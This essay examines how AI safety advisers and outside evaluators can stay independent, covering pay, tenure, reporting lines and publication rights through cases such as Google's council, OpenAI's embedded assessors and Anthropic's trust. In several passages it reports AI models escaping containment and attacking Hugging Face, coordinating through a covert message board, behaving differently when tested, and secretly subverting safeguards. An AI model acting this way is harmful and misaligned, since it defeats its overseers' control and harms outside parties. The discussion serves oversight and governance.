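An adviser who refuses pay and shares can still lose the role, and the company usually decides whether they keep it. The adviser's expected loss from dissenting is the chance of dismissal multiplied by the value of everything they would lose, so protection against dismissal can do more for their independence than refusing money. How much protection the adviser needs depends on what they value.

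Let *M* be the pay and unvested equity that an adviser would lose with the role, and *O* the value of everything else they would lose. Let *p* be the chance that unwelcome advice costs an unprotected adviser the role, and *q* the smaller chance for an adviser with some protection. An unpaid adviser without protection faces an expected loss of *p* × *O*, and a paid adviser with protection faces *q* × (*M* + *O*). The paid adviser has less to fear when:

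**q ÷ p < O ÷ (M + O)**

In the earlier illustration, for an adviser who valued everything else at $500,000, protection had to cut the chance of dismissal from 30% to about 5% to beat refusing the money. For an adviser who valued everything else at $3 million, cutting it to just under 17% would be enough, so fairly weak job security would do more for this second adviser than giving up $2.3 million.

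The comparison covers only the fear of losing the role. An adviser with a secure job and a large shareholding would still lose money whenever a delay hurt the share price, so the comparison supports guaranteeing an adviser's salary but not giving them equity.

### Google's advisory council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

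The trouble started within days, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). On 30 March Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher whom Google had named as a member, said that he had declined the invitation. Google employees then called for James's removal in an open letter, objecting to her views on transgender people and immigrants, among other things. Kowitt's *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (2019) dates the letter to 1 April. The version in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 Google employees as its authors. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its members had ever met.

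The members of Google's AI ethics board were apparently going to be unpaid. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) called membership an "unpaid, toothless position". Two members wrote their own accounts, Bryson in two blog posts and James in an article. Neither mentions a fee, which fits Vox's description but does not confirm it.

Bryson (2019) describes the other terms in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. The council was going to spend its whole first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition. That day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from her, so she was committing to at most four days a year. Google never meant the council to have executive control, but told her it had looked for people who would say exactly what they thought. In a later post, *What leaders are actually for*, Bryson (2019) wrote that she had committed by contract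 for a year. She doubted that it made sense for Google to close the council without even a video call with its members.

The council's end is poor evidence about how companies treat unwelcome advice, because employees' protests brought it down before it had given any. But the case does show that working unpaid gives an adviser no security. It also shows that rules protecting individual members are not enough, because a company that can close the whole council doesn't need a reason to dismiss anyone on it. Members who had sided with the protesters lost their places along with James.

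Floridi was one of them. He had not known who the other members would be, and when he found out, he publicly called James's appointment "a grave error" and recommended that Google remove her. He chose to stay on the council, so at least one unpaid adviser was willing to criticize the company that had just appointed him. This criticism was fairly safe, though, since thousands of Google's own staff agreed with him.

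James had a different kind of tie to Google. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) explained that her think tank relied on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach its audience. She worried about reports that Google suppressed conservative views, and she found the invitation reassuring. Serving unpaid did not change her organization's need for fair treatment from the company she was advising.

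The people who did persuade Google to change course were on its payroll. Nearly 2,500 employees who sign a letter have less to fear than one adviser who objects alone, because the company can hardly dismiss them all. The organizers may be at greater risk than the other signatories. By May, Bryson was discussing allegations that Google was retaliating against leaders of staff protests.

For *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review asked a dozen or so experts what Google should do next. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to publish their criteria for choosing members and to give ethics boards real oversight authority. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted the ethics group to be able to reject projects. Nobody suggested that Google seek members with fewer financial interests. Only Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice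 League raised compensation, and she wanted Google to pay the people from affected communities who reviewed its products.

### Overseers who owe their places to the chief executive

A chief executive has less need to threaten people with dismissal if they owe their places to the chief executive in the first place. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen studied this in *Co-opted Boards* (2014), using data on large American companies. They counted a director as co-opted if the director had joined the board after the chief executive took office:

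**Co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors**

A second version of the measure weights directors by their years of service, because a co-opted director may become more influential with time. Suppose six of a board's ten directors joined under the current chief executive and have served two years each, and the other four have served twelve years each. The simple measure is 0.6, but the weighted measure is 0.2 because the six newcomers account for only 12 of the board's 60 years of combined service.

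Boards with more co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive took office, were less likely to replace the chief executive for poor performance. They also paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to results. Many of these directors met the formal tests of independence. Coles and colleagues found that the percentage of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive predicted how closely a board monitored management better than the percentage who were independent.

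Boards have little reason to dismiss successful chief executives, who tend to stay longer and so accumulate co-opted directors. Coles and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of co-option, but companies differ in many ways that researchers cannot observe. Their finding does agree with evidence that investors reacted less to the sudden death of an independent director if the current chief executive had appointed that director.

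It is harder to reconcile with the work of Guo and Masulis, who found that companies became more willing to dismiss failing chief executives after new rules made them add independent directors. Many of those directors joined under the sitting chief executive, so they count as co-opted by this definition. A possible explanation is that the same rules also had fully independent committees nominate directors, and that this change had its own effect. If so, who chose a director matters more than whether the director arrived before or after the chief executive.

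That distinction matters for AI companies because founders still run several of them. Anyone who becomes a director or adviser at such a company arrives after the chief executive, so the measure gives the same result for a friend the founder invited and a director an outside body elected.

Founders often have the votes to control the board as well. Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani write in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017) that a controlling shareholder can put independent directors on the board and later decline to re-elect them. Public investors have too few votes to do either, so they cannot reward a director who stands up for them or punish one who does not. The usual independence tests check whether a director already has ties to the controlling shareholder, but they do not address the director's wish to keep the seat.

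Bebchuk and Hamdani proposed "enhanced-independence" directors, whom public investors would help appoint and remove. These directors would examine decisions where the controlling shareholder's interests conflict with those of other shareholders. Some countries already had similar rules. In Israel, for example, minority shareholders have a say in electing certain outside directors.

An adviser to a founder-controlled AI company is in a weaker position than the directors Bebchuk and Hamdani were worried about, because those directors can at least vote. Even a vote may not be enough, since most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 left the board within days. Giving public investors a say over a safety adviser's job would not help much either, because they would profit from a risky release along with the founder. A regulator, a trust or another body with a duty to the people who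 might be harmed would need to protect the adviser.

### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

A company that dismisses a critic will usually give some other reason, which may be true. OpenAI attributed its dismissal of three safety researchers to breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Such rules have a legitimate purpose, and raising safety concerns does not excuse an employee who breaks them. But safety researchers handle sensitive information all the time, so a company that wanted to get rid of one could probably find a breach it would have overlooked in somebody else. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who had not criticized it.

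Devin Kim, an engineer, joined xAI in 2024 and gained a leadership position within months. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX, which by then owned it, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) summarizes the lawsuit, which alleges that Kim repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards he wanted. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

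Kim repeated the claim at a New York City Council hearing in October, according to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026). He testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had called AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. The companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the lawsuit. When council members asked a SpaceX government relations manager about the dismissal, she said she did not know about it. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed the manager was lying.

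These are Kim's claims in a suit for damages, and Ba may remember the events very differently. The week before Kim sued, the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's nonprofit, announced him as its new president. His dismissal may have helped his career, at least in the part of the field that values outspokenness.

If Kim's account is accurate, he was fired by Ba, whose decisions he was challenging. He says that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing and that Ba ignored this, so the owner's support for safety in principle did not protect him. Taking a dollar a year would not have protected him either. Ba could have cancelled an unpaid adviser's presentation just as easily, and an unpaid adviser might have found it harder to sue, since employment laws often do not cover volunteers.

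### Judges with guaranteed salaries

At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, Benjamin Franklin proposed that the nation's executive should receive expenses but no salary. He feared that a post offering both power and money would attract the wrong people, and pointed out that George Washington had commanded the army for eight years without pay. Alexander Hamilton seconded the motion, though only so that it could be considered. According to James Madison's notes, the delegates treated it with great respect, more for Franklin's sake than because they found it practical, and put it aside without debate.

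Under the US Constitution, federal judges keep their posts "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life unless they resign or Congress removes them. Congress may not reduce their pay while they serve. Hamilton defended the pay rule in *Federalist* No. 79 (1788), arguing that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He ranked a secure salary second only to a permanent post as a support for judges' independence.

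Hamilton also explained why Congress should be able to raise judges' pay but not cut it. A judge may serve for decades, and a salary that seems extravagant at the start could be inadequate fifty years later. A president's salary can be neither raised nor cut during a term because it only has to last four years. Congress can impeach and convict a judge for serious misconduct, but it cannot remove one for inability. Hamilton defended that limit because he thought disputes over ability would mostly serve personal and political grudges. An AI company that could dismiss an adviser for "unsatisfactory performance" could use that power to act on similar grudges.

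By Hamilton's reasoning, an unpaid judge would be less independent than a paid one, because the judge would have to live on somebody else's money. The Truman Committee worried about the dollar-a-year men for a similar reason.

Judges who lack permanent posts provide some of the best evidence that tenure matters separately from pay. Pennsylvania trial judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years on whether they stay. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon, in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), studied sentences there during the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery. Judges gave longer sentences as their next vote approached. Their salaries did not depend on how they sentenced people, so they were most likely worried about losing their posts. Longer sentences were safer for them because voters notice lenient sentences more than harsh ones.

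Some people would approve of this as accountability, since judges in a democracy should arguably consider what the public wants. The equivalent for an AI adviser is less appealing. If the chief executive decides each year whether to renew the adviser's contract, the adviser has a reason to lean towards the chief executive's view, particularly in the months before renewal. A single long, non-renewable term removes this pressure, whereas a token salary does not.

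### Data protection officers

Judges work for the state, but European law already offers similar protection to data protection officers, who can work for companies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), many organizations must appoint such an officer to advise them on privacy law and check that they follow it. The organization chooses and pays the officer, who may be an employee or an outside contractor.

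Article 38(3) of the GDPR forbids an organization from telling its data protection officer how to carry out the officer's tasks, and from dismissing or penalizing the officer for doing them. Under guidance from the EU's privacy regulators, for example, an organization can disagree with an officer who advises that a use of personal data is risky enough to need a formal assessment, but it cannot dismiss the officer for that advice. A delayed promotion can also count as a penalty. The organization can still dismiss the officer for reasons unrelated to the role, such as theft or harassment.

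The weakness is that an employer can give a false reason for the dismissal. German law makes this harder. A company that is legally required to have a data protection officer can end that employee's contract only for just cause, meaning something serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. This applies even when the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection. The protection lasts for a year after the person stops being the officer, so the employer cannot take away the title and dismiss them a month later without just cause.

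The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in July 2018, less than six months after appointing her. She also led a legal team, and the company said it was reorganizing and would send legal and data protection work to outside providers. German courts decided that this was not the just cause that German law requires, and Leistritz argued that this requirement went further than EU law allowed. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Leistritz* (2022) that countries may give officers this extra protection, provided it does not undermine the GDPR's aims. A country could not, for example, force a company to keep an officer who was no longer qualified or who did not do the job properly.

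Under the basic GDPR rule, a dispute like those at OpenAI and xAI would be about the employer's real motive, which is hard for anyone outside the company to establish. Under the German rule, a court could judge whether the stated reason is serious enough without having to establish the motive. That rule would allow dismissal for a grave breach of confidentiality, but probably not for a minor breach or a convenient reorganization.

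The GDPR does less to protect a data protection officer's independence at the appointment stage. A company can still choose someone who is unlikely to challenge it, and it does not have to follow the officer's advice.

### Meta's Oversight Board and its trust

Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, through an irrevocable trust. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Since the trust pays the members, Meta cannot cut anyone's salary after a decision it dislikes. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The board's charter allows the trustees to remove a member for breaking its code of conduct, but not for the member's decisions about content.

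Members have used this freedom. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. That April, the board publicly criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". It could not undo them, because Meta is bound only by the board's decisions about particular posts, not by its policy recommendations.

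The trust's weakness is that its money can run out. A board that spends $40 million a year, for example, could last three and a quarter years on $130 million. Its members would be very secure at first, but as the balance fell they would have more and more reason to consider whether the company would pay again. The company could avoid this by paying in enough for investment returns to cover the board's budget. At a return of 4% a year, a $40 million budget would require a $1 billion fund. For a single adviser earning $300,000 a year, $7.5 million would be enough, and a leading AI company could easily afford that.

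### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has more power than any of the advisory bodies described so far because it elects directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, with arrangements designed to "insulate" them from any financial interest in the company. They hold no equity, and Anthropic presumably pays them for their time.

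The trust's authority comes from a special class of stock, Class T. In the original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), this stock lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. By early October 2026 they could fill four of the seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. But one of the four was vacant, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Amodei, who would have decided the result if the board had split along those lines.

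Management has no direct power to choose the trustees. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, became a trustee, Anthropic stated that the existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees serve one-year terms, which are very short compared with those of judges or Oversight Board members. But the other trustees vote on who serves next, so a trustee who annoys the chief executive can stay if colleagues support them. The main danger is that a group that picks its own members may come to share the same opinions, and a trustee who disagrees with the rest could lose their seat within a year.

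Shareholders may be able to overrule the trustees. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before Anthropic sold shares to the public, described a provision that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Lawyers who had worked on the trust called this a failsafe to protect shareholders. The essay also said that the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. When loops examined the structure two years later, the agreement was still not public.

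The sale of shares in November 2026 strengthened the founders' control. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, a single special share gives them 50.1% of the general votes. Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's share prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

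The people who could overrule the trustees together own a lot of Anthropic stock. If the trust's directors blocked a model that the founders wanted to release, and the share price fell, employees could lose millions of dollars each. They would then vote on whether to keep the arrangement that had cost them the money. Having no equity would not help the trustees in that vote.

Still, overruling the trustees quietly would be difficult. The founders would have to win over many employees, many of whom joined because they cared about safety, and the public would probably hear about it. Most safety advisers, by contrast, can lose their roles through a single email from an executive. Letting somebody overrule the trustees also has some merit, because they would otherwise answer to nobody. Clarke raised the same problem about directors who follow only their own conscience.

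### How the arrangements compare

| Role | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can remove | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Google's council | Nobody, according to Vox | Google | Google | None needed |
| US federal judge | The government, which cannot cut the salary | The president, with the Senate's approval | Congress, by impeachment and conviction | Serious misconduct |
| EU data protection officer | The organization | The organization | The organization | Anything except doing the job; in Germany, usually just cause only |
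| Member of Meta's Oversight Board | A trust that Meta funds | The trustees, after the first members | The trustees | Breach of the code of conduct, but never a decision about content |
| Trustee of Anthropic's trust | Presumably Anthropic | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The other trustees, by choosing someone else at the end of the year | None needed at the end of a term |

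The data protection officer has the most in common with an ordinary safety adviser. A company chooses and pays the officer, but the law bars it from dismissing them over their advice. Google, by contrast, created its council voluntarily and was free to close it. Until governments give AI safety advisers a similar legal status, an adviser who wants security has to negotiate for it.

A contract could provide much of the independence that forgoing pay is meant to secure. Suppose a company appoints an adviser for a single three-year term at $300,000 a year and pays the full $900,000 at the start into an account that a third party controls. The contract lists the grounds for dismissal, which exclude the content of the adviser's advice, and an outside arbitrator settles any dispute. If the company abolishes the role, the adviser receives the rest of the money, which would be $600,000 after one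 year. Losing the role would then cost the adviser no more in salary than it would cost someone paid a dollar a year, and a person without savings could afford to accept the job.

Such a contract would protect bad advisers as well as good ones, and companies are understandably reluctant to guarantee a job to someone who may turn out to be careless or impossible to work with. Google's employees thought James should never have been on the council, and a three-year guarantee would have made that dispute harder to resolve. A company offering such a contract would have to choose advisers more carefully, though the fixed term would limit how long a bad appointment could last.

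A company could also stop inviting the adviser to meetings while keeping to every term of the contract and paying them in full for three years.

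## Reporting lines, access to information and the right to publish

An adviser with a guaranteed salary and no shares still gets nearly all their information from the company. The company chooses which models and test results the adviser sees, which executives hear the findings, and usually how much the public can read. It has little need to threaten an adviser who sees only part of the evidence and can warn only the manager whose product is at stake.

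Roughly speaking, the chance that an adviser's work prevents a particular danger is three other chances multiplied together:

**Chance of prevention = chance of seeing the evidence × chance of reporting it frankly × chance that someone with authority hears the report and acts on it**

Suppose these chances are 30%, 60% and 50%. The chance of prevention is then 9%. If refusing pay and equity raised the chance of a frank report to 90%, the chance of prevention would rise to 13.5%. If the company instead gave the adviser enough access to raise the chance of seeing the evidence to 90%, it would rise to 27%. The result would be different for an adviser who already sees nearly everything but is afraid to speak up.

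### How internal auditors report

Internal auditors have a similar problem. They check whether their employer's controls work, such as its defences against fraud, and sometimes have to report that a senior manager has made a serious mistake. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, sets rules for them in its *Global Internal Audit Standards*, which took effect in January 2025.

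Under this model, the head of internal audit has two reporting lines. On matters of substance, they answer to the board, usually through its audit committee. The board approves the audit plan and budget, authorizes the appointment or removal of the head of audit, and can meet them without management present. The head of audit answers to a senior manager, often the chief executive, on administrative matters such as expenses and office space, which a part-time board would handle badly.

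Under the standards, the board is also supposed to make sure that auditors can see any records and speak to any staff they need. If the head of audit thinks that management is taking too much risk and cannot settle the matter with them, the head of audit has to take it to the board. The auditor is therefore guaranteed a hearing, but the board decides what to do.

Suppose a safety adviser finds that a new model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. If the adviser reports only to the head of research, who has promised the chief executive a release next month, the board may hear a much milder version of the finding or nothing. An adviser with an internal auditor's reporting lines could take the finding to a board committee, and the head of research could not dismiss them for it.

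Internal auditors earn ordinary salaries. Internal auditing standards protect their judgement mainly through rules about who can hire and dismiss them and rules against obstructing their work. But companies normally keep internal audit reports confidential, so this arrangement helps directors much more than it helps the public. It also works badly if the directors want to take the risk that an auditor reports.

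OpenAI's internal safety advice reaches the board less directly. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs. The recommendation goes first to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

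The pilot that OpenAI began in November 2026 is the closest current test of whether outsiders can scrutinize an AI company from inside without taking its money. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are doing quite different jobs in it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the first three groups' work, and Transluce has published its own terms.

| Group | What it examines | Some of its terms |
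|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
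| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | A six-week pilot, with no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce's terms are the most useful for separating pay from other kinds of dependence. From early December, its staff can use a few of OpenAI's models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also study selected internal tests and many records from earlier training and testing. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

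OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary precautions for a company with valuable secrets, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so an unreasonable refusal would do some harm to OpenAI's reputation.

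If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee or, if that fails, raise it directly with the committee. This resembles an internal auditor's right to go over a manager's head, although management still chooses the staff and makes the first decision about what they can see.

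Transluce could also lose future work with OpenAI. The two intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. OpenAI will therefore know how Transluce behaved during the pilot before committing to the larger project. An assessor could be tempted to soften its first report to get a second assessment, even if neither assessment is paid.

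### Money, tokens and cooling-off periods

METR's funding rules are stricter than those of many nonprofits. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. The restriction on employee donations covers gifts of employees' shares, which a ban on company money alone would not cover.

METR accepts a lot of free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them could hurt its other work. But METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it depends less on any one company. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest it has not managed to remove.

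Goodfire's position is harder to classify. According to a report in The Information, relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good on its own. If this is right, its owners gave up far more money than any adviser who works for a dollar. Yet Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. I think both can be true, because owners who turn down a buyout can still do work whose main purpose is to help OpenAI.

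OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between two roles that could conflict. An assessor who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to please its managers, and a year's wait would weaken that reason. The wait also limits how much people who have just left OpenAI can assess their own work. The internal audit standards presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired when they assess an activity they were responsible for in the previous twelve months.

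### What the assessors can publish

In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these give AI companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible when an assessor has found, for example, a prompt that gets past all of a model's safeguards, since publishing it at once would help attackers. It is harder to justify if the company uses the time to release the model before customers can read about its faults.

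AI companies may also request redactions. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, parts of which Mowshowitz quotes, lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

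A separate rule covers what OpenAI employees tell Apollo. If an engineer says the company skipped an important test, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless rumours, but it also gives the company considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

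Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it too must show the report to OpenAI in advance and consider redaction requests. It also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee.

That restriction is serious because internal models have already caused harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in an unreleased model, the committee would learn about it, but the public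 would not hear about it from Transluce.

### The access that Altman promised

After details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Many safety researchers told NPR that the November programme fell far short of that promise.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gave three reasons in September why access matters. First, outside evaluators used to test a model mostly in its final version, shortly before release, when a dangerous model might already have been in use inside the company for months. Second, many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the model alone. Third, models may recognize a test and behave differently during it.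 An evaluator with an employee's access could look at earlier versions, internal records and the way staff work.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews help outsiders because staff can tell them what they are missing.

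Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the people with the most to tell. For example, an engineer who believes a manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to approach an assessor who must then inform OpenAI.

The Hugging Face attack suggests how informal access might help an outside adviser. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests that led to the attack, but advised that stopping them "was not required". After Hugging Face detected the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. An outsider reading the staff's discussions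 might have seen the pattern earlier, but one whom OpenAI had assigned only a few selected tests would have had little chance.

OpenAI's defence is that this is only a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing particular safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting with limited access is reasonable for a company that worries about leaks, because someone who can read every internal message can also do a lot of damage, deliberately or by accident.

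OpenAI fairly points out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, but METR (2025) had already described AEF-1, a general standard for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak knew the subject well because he had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. However, his dismissal gives him a personal dispute with OpenAI. He thought embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access and were not there to do one specific job.

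Apollo has since made a similar complaint from inside the programme. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 4 December). Apollo had planned to ask whether models were subverting safeguards in training, testing and everyday internal use. Researchers at Nightingale said the narrower scope could prevent a definite answer.

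Apollo's public complaint is the best evidence so far of how the assessors behave when they disagree with OpenAI. Apollo made it less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, when it still needed the company's cooperation for months of work. Its right to discuss the limits of its access evidently had some value, but the complaint has not so far got Apollo the access it wanted.

### What Anthropic pledged and what METR could print

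Altman's promise followed a similar one from Anthropic, which announced in October that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because bank examiners have legal authority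 and a bank cannot make them leave.

Anthropic expects independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. Operational independence is harder, because the embedded team could not work if Anthropic took back the laptops it provided. METR itself would survive that, but it would lose the best view any outsider has of Anthropic.

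Anthropic has given up any veto over what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Redactions can still remove a great deal. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial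 one, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about that evidence. METR's refusal of company money helps a little here, because readers need to know more about the reviewer when they can check less of the evidence themselves.

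The same access led METR to disagree with Anthropic on one important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. NPR reported that METR's findings about Anthropic worried researchers and prompted calls for new regulation. An internal adviser could have reached the same conclusion in a memo that nobody outside the company read.

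### The Safety and Security Committee

Transluce cannot publish what it finds about internal models, so a lot depends on the committee that receives the full report, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. Its other members in 2024 included Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and it can delay a release until they deal with its concerns.

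In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It needed the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions in return. Not For Private Gain describes several that bear on the committee:

- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
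- The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release.
- The company has to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

These are far stronger powers than any embedded assessor has, and the committee has used them. Kolter testified during Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback. Nobody has published which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped something dangerous or only asked for routine paperwork.

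The committee's weakness is its access to information. Its members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. It is also not publicly known whether, before the attack on Hugging Face, anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the attack.

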